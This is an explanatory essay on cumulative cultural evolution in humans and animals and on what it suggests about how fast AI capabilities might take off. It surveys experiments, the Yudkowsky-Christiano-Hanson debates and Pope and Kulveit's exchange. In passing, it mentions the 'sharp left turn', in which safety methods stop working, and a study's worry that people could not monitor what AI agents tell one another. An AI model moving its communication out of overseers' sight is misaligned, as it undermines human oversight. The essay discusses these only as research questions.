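Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, tried to produce a ratchet in the laboratory. They asked ten chains of ten people to fold a sheet of A4 paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible, and another ten chains to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person watched for five minutes and then built for five. A newcomer joined every two and a half minutes, so neighbours in the chain overlapped. The finished planes and towers stayed on display with their measurements beside them.

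The first planes flew 226.5 centimetres on average and the tenth flew 714.6. Tower height rose from 33.5 to 53.3 centimetres. The tower result is weaker. The difference between the first and tenth towers was only just significant, and only on the more lenient one-tailed test, although the upward trend over all ten positions was clear. Results within individual chains fluctuated a great deal.

Nothing here suggests that improvement speeds up. In their review, Caldwell and Millen call the average gain "steady", and ten points that vary this much could not distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve in either direction. There must be a limit to how good the planes and towers can get, as there is for the pigeons' routes. The designs of separate chains also grew more alike towards the end, which suggests that people were converging on the same few good solutions. In the wheel experiment at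 Lille, five generations closed nearly three quarters of the gap between the first students' average and the fastest possible wheel. A chain on a task like this can show that a ratchet holds, but not how improvement proceeds when there is always something further to find.

The paper-plane experiments also leave open how faithful copying must be. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* says Caldwell and Millen's work suggests that people can sometimes do without teaching and imitation, but points out that most people have folded a paper plane before and that a newcomer can copy the fold marks from a finished one. In a less familiar task, building a device from clay and reeds to carry weight, chains improved when people could imitate the maker but not when they saw only the product. However, the people who saw only the product had no information about how well it had worked. A 2024 review,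 *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, concludes that teaching and language make accumulation more likely.

### A puzzle box for three species

If faithful copying is what other animals lack, they should fail where children succeed, and the children who succeed should be the ones who copy and teach. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), using a box that opened in three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while three- and four-year-old children got increasingly attractive stickers.

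After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. The experimenters also trained one female from each of four other groups to open the whole box, but her companions did little better. No capuchin had reached the third stage after 53 hours. Of the 35 children, 15 reached it within two and a half hours.

The children also told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied one another's actions and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won, whereas the apes and monkeys never gave food away voluntarily. All 15 children who reached the last stage had copied others or received instruction or gifts, and none of the 11 children without such support got that far. Dean and colleagues found little evidence for the rival explanations they checked, such as animals stealing rewards, dominant animals hogging the box, or animals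 settling for carrots.

Eight years later Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, added a control that the original study lacked. They gave the same box to 35 children of the same age, each working alone for up to 20 minutes, and found that children could reach the last stage without help. The 11 unsupported children in the first study may have had little interest in the box, which would explain both why they made no progress and why nobody helped them.

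The difference between the species remains large. But if a four-year-old can open the box alone, that difference may come partly from how children think about buttons and dials, so the experiment no longer isolates copying as the cause. Reindl and colleagues therefore argue that the box tests cumulative culture in the minimum sense but not in the stricter one.

### Stability without faithful copying

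Dan Sperber, Nicolas Claidière and other supporters of cultural attraction theory think calculations based on copying fidelity rest on a mistaken assumption, because people can keep a tradition stable by reconstructing it even when they copy badly. A child who forgets one turn of a knot can often work out the missing turn from what the knot is for.

The formula can account for this objection. If a learner who miscopies a step works it out for herself with probability *r*, the step survives with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 0.9 and *r* at one half, the effective fidelity is 0.95 and the skill lasts twice as long. Reconstruction can therefore make up for inaccurate copying, but only where a learner has some way to find the missing piece. She can feel that a knot is slipping, but she cannot taste the cyanide that remains in manioc after the bitterness has gone, so if she drops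 the step that removes it, nothing will prompt her to restore it.

*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* reaches a similar compromise and describes how people make copying more faithful in such cases. Adults draw attention to what matters in a demonstration, and preschool children copy more exactly when an adult presents an action as the way things are done rather than as a means to an end. *Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* proposes another way to reconcile the two sides, in which people copy bodily actions faithfully and largely regardless of their purpose.

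Another doubt, raised by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and reviewed by Caldwell and Millen, is that accurate copying does not help if the learner then abandons what she copied. Budgerigars that watched another bird reach food with its beak or its foot used the same method for their first two attempts, but the difference between the groups then disappeared. Heyes concludes that cumulative culture needs something that protects what individuals have learned from others against their own later trial and error. A ratchet also needs some way to reject bad variants. Lewis and Laland found that when losses were rare and modifications frequent, groups filled up with useless variants.

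### Accumulation that stops and accumulation that need not

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other systems of inheritance, parental effects and epigenetic inheritance (in which parents pass on changes in how genes work without changing the genes themselves). They conclude that neither cumulative change nor high fidelity is unique to human culture, so neither is likely to explain why humans came to dominate.

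ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex, and chimpanzee tool use, which goes back thousands and perhaps millions of years. Simulations support the idea that cultural accumulation arises easily. The artificial navigators in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* improve their routes over generations without teaching or language.

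On this view, human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Epigenetic and parental effects accumulate for a while, then reach constraints and stop, and Morgan thinks the same happens to animal cultures. Human culture, he said in a release that SciTechDaily reprinted, "can accumulate but then it never has to stop". The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* adds that animal cultures affect a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human culture affects a growing number.

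"Never has to stop" is a strong claim about a process only a few hundred thousand years old, and scientists have observed whales for only a tiny part of their history. The distinction is still good, and it agrees with Lewis and Laland's simulation, in which gains could plateau even when loss was low. A forecaster who knows that AI systems copy well still has to find out whether their gains will plateau.

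### What AI systems inherit

AI systems do copy extremely well in one respect. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are stored in a file, so a developer can run a thousand identical copies or restore an old one years later. This makes *p* in the arithmetic above effectively 1, whereas no apprentice has ever received a master's whole skill this way.

A deployed system can lose what it learns in use. A language model works from its weights and its context window, the limited text it can take into account at one time. An agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps) may spend an afternoon finding out why a program crashes, but the discovery disappears when the session ends unless the agent has written it down or the developer later trains it into the weights.

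*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook et al., 2024) was an early study of both routes, using agents that learn from reward by trial and error. In one version, each new generation learned from its predecessors within its context, which the paper compares to accumulating knowledge. In the other, it learned through changes to its weights, which the paper compares to accumulating skill. Accumulation occurred in both versions, provided that training balanced learning from others with learning alone.

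*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) is the most detailed test of the written route. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules about what wins and what ends the game. In one condition, a single agent played eight "lives" in a world and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The layout changed from life to life, so only general rules were worth passing on. An agent given the designer's own 300-character summary almost always won, so the notes were long enough to hold those rules.

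All six models that Liu tested learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, four of them had learned about as much as the single agent had after four lives, and the other two had learned less than that. Liu then varied the handover to find the cause. A fresh agent with the complete record of earlier lives did about as well as one that had lived them, but limiting the record to 300 characters reduced performance. For the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 82 and 70 per cent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Telling the writer to revise the old note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed and what was still open, did not help much.

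Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions, so they leave out partial evidence for a rule that takes several lives to work out. Suppose one agent sees a lamp blink just before the game stops but can't interpret it. It leaves the lamp out of its note, so the next agent, which sees the other half of the pattern, can't connect the two. Human chains may suffer less from this. The paper-plane folders could inspect every earlier plane, and in a video-game experiment that Liu took as a model, chains of eight people who passed on written messages learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The comparison is loose, however, because people in that experiment did not face a new layout each time.

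The chains learned slowly, but their scores were still rising in the eighth generation. The notes, however, had levelled off. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30 per cent of the rules correctly after the first life and 50 per cent by the fifth, and then stayed there. Counting the skills a group gains and loses predicts roughly this plateau. A rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89 per cent of the time, and a missing rule appeared in the next note 14 per cent of the time. If *s* is the share of rules that a note gets right, gains and losses balance when 0.11*s* = 0.14(1 − *s*), which gives 56 per cent. The calculation is rough, because it treats easy and hard rules alike and ignores the few that notes stated wrongly.

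Results from other recent experiments are mixed. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two agents had to develop a shared code over 200 rounds. By round 30, the running note meant to collect their insights contained only general reminders, such as to reuse whatever had worked, and it never improved after that. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports more promising transfer. Groups of strong models invented languages, and some of these passed to new agents, including weaker ones that could not have invented a language themselves. This comes close to the stricter definition of cumulative culture, though the paper claims only that current models have the ingredients for it. The paper also raises the concern that people could not monitor what such agents tell one another.

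*TerraLingua* (2026) gives its agents more freedom. They live in a simulated world, where they make artefacts such as texts and build on those left by others. Lineages of artefacts developed, along with rules and institutions, but only when scarcity, the agents' limited cognition and the shared artefacts reinforced one another. This is closer to open-endedness than a game with six rules. So far, agents that pass on notes about a fixed task tend to level off, much as people do when building spaghetti towers, and there is little evidence that they can keep improving on an open-ended one.

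Developers can also combine the two routes. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a design in which agents work on problems near the limit of their ability, a shared memory keeps the best answers, and light training then writes those answers into each agent's weights. Once a lesson is in the weights, it is copied as exactly as everything else there and no longer depends on anyone's note. Losses happen earlier, when the system chooses what to keep, and a memory of best answers would not include the blinking lamp.

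## The argument from the rise of humans

Human ancestors may have crossed a fidelity threshold like the one in Lewis and Laland's simulation, and people who expect a sudden AI takeoff often treat the human case as their best precedent. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humans are biologically close to chimpanzees.
2. Human power grew very fast by evolutionary standards.
3. One change caused this growth.
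4. AI development could contain a similar change.

Humans and chimpanzees are closely related species that descend from the same apes, and a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But the two species have had very different effects on the world. There are between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees and about eight billion people, and by Henrich's figures humans and their livestock make up more than 98 per cent of the biomass of vertebrates on land.

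Whether this happened fast depends on the timescale. Hominids made stone tools about 2.5 million years ago and fires about 1.5 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and lived by hunting and gathering for most of the time since. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, in the last 0.2 per cent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines parted. That is abrupt on the scale of genetic evolution but slow on the scale of a human life. Writing came some 6,000 years, or about 300 generations, after the first farms, and farmers living in between would not have noticed a takeoff.

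The rise of humans suggests different speeds for an AI takeoff depending on what changed in humans. If a small change to the brain made each individual far more capable, AI developers who found a similar change might see the result as soon as they had trained the next system. If the change only allowed people to start accumulating knowledge, most of their power came later, from the accumulated knowledge, and the speed of an AI takeoff would depend on how fast AI systems can accumulate knowledge.

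### A better brain or a shared stock of knowledge

In a written online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky argues that the decisive change was in the individual brain. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. The same brains later built nuclear power plants, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no ancestor had practised. Selection cannot have trained people for each of these fields separately, and it works by adding a few genes at a time. He concludes that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain design can open up a very wide range of abilities at once.

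An AI developer could do more with such a discovery than evolution could. Yudkowsky argues that once a human-like design works, its owners can make it a hundred times larger by adding processors and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. The system could also improve its own design. In *How is this not a surface analogy?*, from his debate with Hanson, he argued that an intelligence explosion would come mainly from such self-improvement. People could not keep up by buying the improvements, even if AI systems traded them with one another, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human cortex.

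Hanson raised this objection before the debate, which took place mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *Two draft papers*, an email of June 2006, he pointed out that a person can share ideas within her own head far more easily than with other people, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share. A single mind innovates very slowly compared with the whole economy. An AI system that improved itself in isolation would therefore need a much more effective way of producing knowledge. It would also have to share ideas internally so much more easily than with outsiders that this advantage outweighed everything the rest of the world was doing. Hanson thought this was logically possible but saw no reason to expect it.

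If Hanson is right about where human power comes from, a forecaster should compare an AI system with human civilization, including its libraries and computers, rather than with one clever person. A new system that only matched one person would have to overtake thousands of years of accumulated work, and being slightly cleverer would not be enough.

This argument has two problems. First, an AI system can read the results of human cultural accumulation instead of repeating it. Second, the pace of that accumulation partly reflects human biology. People sleep, age and die, and they have to specialise because nobody lives long enough to learn everything. A machine has none of these limits, so it might accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, even if culture fully explains human success. Hanson's reading still rules out the easiest route to a sudden takeoff, in which one design change quickly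 makes a system more powerful than everyone else combined.

### The evidence for culture

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues published a comparison of two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orang-utans on the same tests. On tests of space, quantity and cause and effect, chimpanzees did about as well as the children. On social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about twice as many right. The researchers took this to support the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans are born with special skills for learning from one another and use those skills to develop their other abilities.

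The result fits Hanson's reading well, but it has limits. The demonstrators were human, which may have favoured the children. Even if toddlers only match chimpanzees at physical reasoning, adults could still be better at it, apart from anything they have learned from others. Reindl's finding that four-year-olds could open the puzzle box alone suggests that children may also be better than chimpanzees at working things out.

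If culture were all that mattered, apes raised by people should catch up with humans. The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* discusses Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up human skills as a baby by watching his keepers try to teach his mother. He remained far behind people, so human brains must differ in some way that matters. That difference need not be in general reasoning, since Kanzi may have lacked the ability to absorb most of what was around him. Children who grow up without human company do not show impressive reasoning either, but they have suffered so much neglect that they are poor evidence.

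Henrich and his colleagues go further than Hanson's email. *What Makes Us Smart* (2023) argues that human brilliance comes from communities sharing information over generations rather than from raw computing capacity, and that the products of this process make people cleverer in turn. Henrich argues elsewhere that genes and culture have driven each other's evolution for over a million years. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he applies the same idea to language, which others often attribute to a sudden genetic change. He thinks language probably began with a couple of hand gestures, and that people then added more symbols and later a little syntax. In his view, each improvement helped them pass on more culture.

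This account casts doubt on the premise of a single cause, because it describes a loop in which brains, language and know-how improved together. It would also explain why general reasoning and the capacity for culture seem to have appeared at about the same time in the same species, which would be an odd coincidence if they arose independently.

The simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, by Michael Muthukrishna, Michael Doebeli, Maciej Chudek and Henrich, contains such a loop. Agents are born, learn either alone or from others, and may move to another group. Their survival then depends on how much useful knowledge they have acquired and on the size of their brains, since a larger brain holds more knowledge but is harder to feed and to give birth to. With suitable settings, larger brains favour social learning, which makes more knowledge available, which in turn supports larger brains.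 Groups also grow and childhoods lengthen. In some cases, groups come to know far more than any member could have discovered alone.

In the simulation, growth takes off only in a narrow range of conditions, which depend partly on the mating system and on how well the environment rewards knowledge. That may be why few species resemble humans. The real-world data fit the model's main relationships only weakly, and other accounts of human evolution remain possible. Still, the simulation shows that growth can take off without a single dramatic mutation, once conditions allow the feedback loop to sustain itself.

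### What evolution selected for and what developers select for

Christiano accepts that humans gained power abruptly but thinks this has little bearing on AI, because natural selection was not optimizing for that power. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science or accumulating culture could therefore go unused for millions of years. Selection also does not favor skills that would matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even when the group would gain enormously.

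More generally, he argues that a quantity under steady selection tends to change gradually, while other quantities can jump. If battery makers compete on price, the price will fall by a few per cent a year, but the colour of the casing may change overnight. On this view, technological ability could jump in apes because evolution was not steadily selecting for it, but it should improve gradually in AI because developers select for usefulness throughout. If some simple change makes systems much more general, developers will adopt it early, while their systems are still weak, so the first general systems will be worse than people.

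Yudkowsky replied that this explains away the only relevant case without replacing it. He agreed that progress may look different when people aim for general ability, but argued that the human case still shows that such a small step exists in the space of possible designs. He added that Christiano had not used the case to derive a curve for progress when humans do the designing. The criticism is fair, but it does not make the probability of a jump any clearer.

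The simulation by Muthukrishna and his colleagues raises a different difficulty for Christiano's argument. Selection favours useful knowledge in every generation of that model, and takeoff still happens, so the human jump may not have required evolution to neglect the ability that mattered. This makes a sudden rise in AI ability more plausible. AI systems might first need to learn well enough on their own, after which feedback from learning what other systems had found could raise their ability very quickly. But learning from others helps so much in the simulation partly because large brains have drawbacks and lives are short. AI systems can grow without the limit that the birth canal places on human brains, and they don't die of old age, so they might keep learning by themselves.

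Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) divided Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that evolution overlooked simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Ngo put the probability of this at 50 per cent. The second, which he put at 30 per cent, is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems.

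On the question about apes, he considered three possible explanations for their lack of advanced culture and estimated how likely each was to be the main one:

- Culture is not very useful until a species has better general and social skills (40 per cent). The extra value of copying at 95 rather than 90 per cent fidelity is one reason to think so. Another is that culture may be worth more in larger groups, and growing group size may have driven the growth of human brains.
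- Culture would be useful, but natural selection does not reward it directly (45 per cent). Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, speakers may lie, and listeners may not return the favour. But altruism faces similar problems and still evolved, perhaps by starting among relatives, so Ngo was not sure that these barriers were high enough.
- Cultural skills are too complex for a species without strong general skills to acquire (15 per cent). A human infant's ability to learn a language is the obvious candidate.

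Only the explanation based on missing rewards supports Christiano. The other two, which together have 55 per cent, suggest that some abilities suddenly become valuable or attainable once others are in place. This could also happen to an AI system whose developers aimed at usefulness from the beginning.

On the question about developers, Ngo gave the example of *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, after which much of the AI field dismissed neural networks. He doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted its huge benefits for chimpanzees. He also gave reasons to think that AI is more prone to jumps than other technologies. Optimisation algorithms work out most of the details of a neural network, and people understand those details poorly, so people may miss a high-level idea for a long time. Developers may also not know how to specify the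 abilities they want, and may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over. In that case, their aim of making AI useful would do less to keep progress smooth.

Computing power could make the jump larger. An idea that doubles a computer's output adds 10 units on a machine that produces 10, and 1,000 on one that produces 1,000. So if computing power keeps growing while everybody overlooks the idea, the eventual gain is larger, although output still only doubles. Ngo thought ideas and computing power might now multiply each other in this way, whereas in the past one could more often substitute for the other, but he wasn't confident about this.

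In the comments under Ngo's post, a reader multiplied the two estimates and got only a 15 per cent chance that Christiano's argument works, which seemed a strong reason to expect a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that his post was a rebuttal to a rebuttal of one piece of support for one argument, and that he lost confidence at each level, so he had changed his mind only slightly. Other readers thought a simple route from ape to human should count in favour of a jump, since developers could stumble on a simple change more easily than on a complicated one. One of them said that Christiano could be right even if developers searched no better than evolution did, as long as they always judged systems by their usefulness.

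Ngo then restated the disagreement as a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilization. If evolution had merely been selecting for the wrong things, the monkeys' progress should be much smoother than human progress was. If useful intelligence is inherently lumpy, the breeder would see long stagnation and then a similar surge. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting the surge. He also gave a reason for AI progress to be smoother: an animal has to be competent all round to survive, but an AI system can be valuable while it still has large gaps in its abilities, because people can do the parts of a job that it can't.

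### Language models and the culture they already have

Breeding monkeys for intelligence would be slow partly because they would have little culture to learn from. Before there was much culture, apes faced little selection pressure to get better at absorbing it, and without those skills culture didn't grow. Once this deadlock broke, the skills and the culture could grow quickly together.

Unlike early humans, language models learn from an enormous body of text that people had already written, so their developers could reward even a weak ability to use it. The stock of human knowledge also stays roughly constant during a model's training, whereas the stock available to early humans grew as they became better at using it. If the human surge came from knowledge and the ability to use it growing together, it gives little reason to expect a similar surge in language models, whose abilities should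 rise as they get better at using existing knowledge.

This is the strongest reason the cultural account gives for doubting a jump, and it uses the same evidence about apes and children against the sudden view. But it has two weak points. First, progress at using a large library may not be gradual, since a system might understand very little of what it reads until it acquires some particular skill. Second, the library stays fixed only while people do nearly all the writing. Once AI systems add a substantial share of new knowledge and train on it, the library and the ability to use it can again grow together. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication and its small saving in Gemini's training time are early examples of AI systems adding to the library.

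### Pope's estimate

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope tried to explain the human surge with a calculation. He was arguing against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system will suddenly become capable across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. In most species, he says, what an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it, and only a slight shift in the balance of genes carries over. Culture let humans keep part of what they learned, and learning in a brain is far faster than genetic evolution.

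He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so one person makes roughly 1.2 billion updates. If only one in 10,000 of these updates becomes a lasting part of culture, each generation adds about 120,000, compared with one update to the genes. By this estimate, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

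The calculation depends on the two kinds of update being comparable, but they are different things. One brain update adjusts connections in one head in response to a moment's experience, and most of what it records, such as where somebody left a knife, is of no use to anyone else. One genetic generation tests variants across a whole population by whether their carriers survive and have children, and the result can last for a million years. Pope calls his estimate conservative and argues that each brain update probably accumulates more information than a genetic one, but he has no measurement of either. If a genetic generation were worth a thousand brain updates, the ratio would fall to about 120. If, in addition, only one update in a million reached the lasting stock, the ratio would be close to one. The estimate for a single person also does not account for people learning many of the same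 things as their neighbours.

The figure of 100,000 doesn't fit history either, at least if it refers to useful adaptation over the whole human past. At that rate, culture would have matched 20,000 years (1,000 generations) of genetic adaptation in about two months, and genes could never have kept up. Yet *Limits to Learning* points out that for most of the history of the species, culture changed slowly enough for the human body to adapt to it. For example, people evolved to be weaker as tools took over work that muscles had done. Stone tools also changed very little for long stretches. The ratio probably started much lower and rose, or else much of what people passed on made little difference to how they lived.

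The calculation bears on a dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano expects AI systems to overtake human researchers at about the time they work as fast as humans. He compared this with cultural evolution, which must have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that was. Nobody can give a date, partly because there is no agreed unit for comparing their speeds. Christiano is right that a process that starts slower than another and ends faster must match the other's speed at some point, but that period may be short. Yudkowsky noted that humans went from mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale.

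Pope's main conclusion does not depend on the exact ratio, since a ratio of a few hundred would still make the human case unusual. He argues that animals were losing a huge amount of learning, that culture removed this bottleneck once, and that AI development has no comparable waste for a new process to recover. His explanation would fail only if animals had not been losing much useful learning, or if AI development had a similar bottleneck.

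He gives several reasons for thinking that it doesn't. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of small models from scratch and deleting them all after a slight adjustment to the training recipe. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Each new model does start from scratch, so the computing power that went into older ones is in a sense lost. But each generation uses several times more than the last. If each run uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together come to about 11 per cent of the new one, so recovering all that computing power would add very little.

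Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the human surge, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before. He also thinks researchers could study both in existing systems, whereas an argument from human evolution gives them nothing to test.

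However, deployed systems lose much of what they learn when a session ends, an objection the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raises against Pope. This loss is more like what happens to the animals in Pope's argument than anything in training is. But it would be a comparable bottleneck only if systems learned much more in use than in training, and neither Pope nor Kulveit quantifies the difference.

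### Kulveit's reply

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and this prompted Kulveit (2023) to challenge its biology in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals had many ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young and the young imitate them, mothers influence their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and a beaver inherits its parents' dam. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex, and Kulveit thinks that gives young monkeys ample capacity to learn by imitation.

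He finds it suspicious that no other species passed on more learning if doing so was so valuable and the means were available. He thinks ancestral humans were probably already passing on as much as was worthwhile, until something else changed and made it useful to pass on more. Children's ability to absorb huge amounts of knowledge today doesn't show that this ability came first, because humans have evolved for about 10,000 generations in a world that culture had already altered. Similarly, we wouldn't infer from how much chihuahuas differ from wolves that their ancestors were unusually harmless wolves.

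Kulveit's preferred explanation for the change is that culture became a second evolutionary search. A practice spreads like an infection if each person who has it passes it on average to more than one new person. Once practices spread this way, they began to compete and change in their own right. The search ran across many brains at once and did not end when any one person died. It found large advantages, such as fire, symbolic communication and specialised trade. On this view, human power grew mainly because this search began, and less because of how much information parents passed to their children.

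Kulveit illustrates the difference with an imaginary world in which any ancestor who repeats a particular string of 128 bits, the equivalent of 16 characters of ordinary text, can cast a spell that raises fitness by half. Every ape has more than enough capacity to pass the string on, but none has it, so nothing happens until someone stumbles on it, and then a great deal changes at once. In Pope's account the bottleneck is limited capacity to transmit information, whereas here it is a missing piece of information. Kulveit does not claim that culture began this way, but he argues that if nobody knows whether it did, Pope cannot conclude that the human case has nothing to teach about AI.

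Pope answered that the animals' other channels were already full. A young monkey that learns 50 foods from its mother has an advantage over one that must find them all alone, but her grandchildren will learn about 50 foods too. The advantage stays the same from one generation to the next, whereas in humans, culture kept increasing it. Morgan and Feldman found that epigenetic inheritance and parental effects accumulate for a while and then stop, which supports his point. Pope added that his bottleneck need not be the whole explanation, since other conditions, such as a suitable environment and animals that pay attention to each other, may also have been necessary. He thinks that as long as wasted learning was one of the necessary conditions, its absence from AI training makes a similar surge unlikely.

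Kulveit disagreed, replying that mirror neurons could have carried more information than they did, so the channels were not full and the limit must have been the value of further learning. He also objected that if "wasted resource" can mean anything people later learned to exploit, even the energy in firewood, the claim becomes hard to refute but no longer has much bearing on AI. Pope has the stronger argument on whether animal traditions accumulate without limit. But it remains unclear whether channel capacity or the value of further learning set the limit, because the two would look the same from outside.

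If more transmitted data caused the human surge, forecasters should watch for a large store of learning that AI systems currently discard. If the cause was more like a new code, they should also watch for changes in how systems communicate. Kulveit compares symbolic language to plugging a modem into an old telephone line, which could always have carried more than voices. Developers now often transfer knowledge between models by training one on a large amount of human-language text written by another. Kulveit mentions a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler for models to exchange information in a form that suits them better. If that worked as language did for people, systems could learn more from each other with no change in the amount of data or computing power, and a forecaster who tracked only those two would not predict the change.

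## Whether accumulation speeds up, and what makes it do so

Pope and Kulveit disagree about what set off the human surge, but both think culture grew quickly once the surge began. Quick growth could mean that the stock of knowledge grows each century by the same amount, by the same percentage, or by a rising percentage. Only the last would lead a forecaster to expect explosive growth.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

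If *A* stands for the amount of accumulated knowledge or technology, one equation covers all three cases:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The left side is the speed at which *A* grows, *k* sets the general pace, and *r* determines how much the existing stock contributes to further growth. If *r* is 0, the stock makes no difference and growth is linear. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, with the stock growing at a constant percentage rate, like a savings account with fixed interest. If *r* is greater than 1, the percentage rate rises as the stock grows, and growth is hyperbolic.

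The difference shows in how long each doubling takes. The table gives the years per doubling when *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.01.

| *r* | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 117 | 166 |
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

When *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by the end of that period.

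On a graph whose vertical axis rises in equal multiples (1, 10, 100), exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upward. In *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, the ecologist John Halley (2026) gives the human population as an example of the upward bend. If the species had begun with a single couple, it would have doubled 32 times since, and for most of history the doublings came faster and faster.

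### Ideas from ideas, and ideas from people

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) report in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* that counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries can increase exponentially over time. They modelled this growth and concluded that it can happen only if people pass culture on and existing culture makes them more creative, as in the earlier arithmetic where each skill led to new ones. This corresponds to an *r* of 1.

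Enquist and colleagues also suggest how the deadlock between early culture and the skills to absorb it could have broken. If individuals first became more creative on their own, they would have produced enough useful knowledge to make learning from each other worthwhile.

For *r* to exceed 1, each existing idea must yield more new ones as the stock grows. Combination could do this in principle, since ten ideas form 45 pairs and 20 ideas form 190. But people need time to try the pairs and to learn what is already known. Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) starts from a model by Henrich in which a population of fixed size improves its skills at a steady rate. When Mesoudi made complex skills harder to learn, improvement slowed and reached a ceiling. His change did not reproduce the early exponential growth seen in historical records,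 so it is at best a partial explanation.

A larger population can make up for a shortage of time to invent, because it contains more potential inventors and everyone can benefit from each invention. Economists call ideas "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Inventing something takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million use it.

### Kremer's derivation

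The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this point with Thomas Malthus's view that food supply limits population. In his simplest model, *L* is population, *A* is technology, and the argument has five steps:

1. Land is fixed, so total output is *A* × *L*^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1. Twice as many farmers on the same land produce less than twice as much food.
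2. Output per person is therefore *A* × *L*^(*a*−1), which falls as the population rises. People multiply while they have more than a certain income and decline when they have less, so the population settles where income equals that level. This makes *L* proportional to *A*^(1/(1−*a*)).
3. The growth rate of population is then 1/(1−*a*) times the growth rate of technology. If 1−*a* is one third, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people.
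4. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. The growth rate of technology is therefore *g* × *L*, where *g* is the inventiveness of one person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together make the growth rate of population *g*/(1−*a*) × *L*. Writing *c* for *g*/(1−*a*) and multiplying by *L* gives d*L*/d*t* = *c* × *L*².

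This is the general growth equation with an *r* of 2. Twice as many people produce twice the growth rate, so population is hyperbolic.

Step 4 applies to groups that share their inventions, so it does not imply that populous countries grow faster. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it used inventions from all over the world. Kremer also considered that poverty may make people invent less, which might explain the low research output of India and China in his time. This need not change the long-run result, because in the model better technology supports more people without making them poorer.

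### A million years of population

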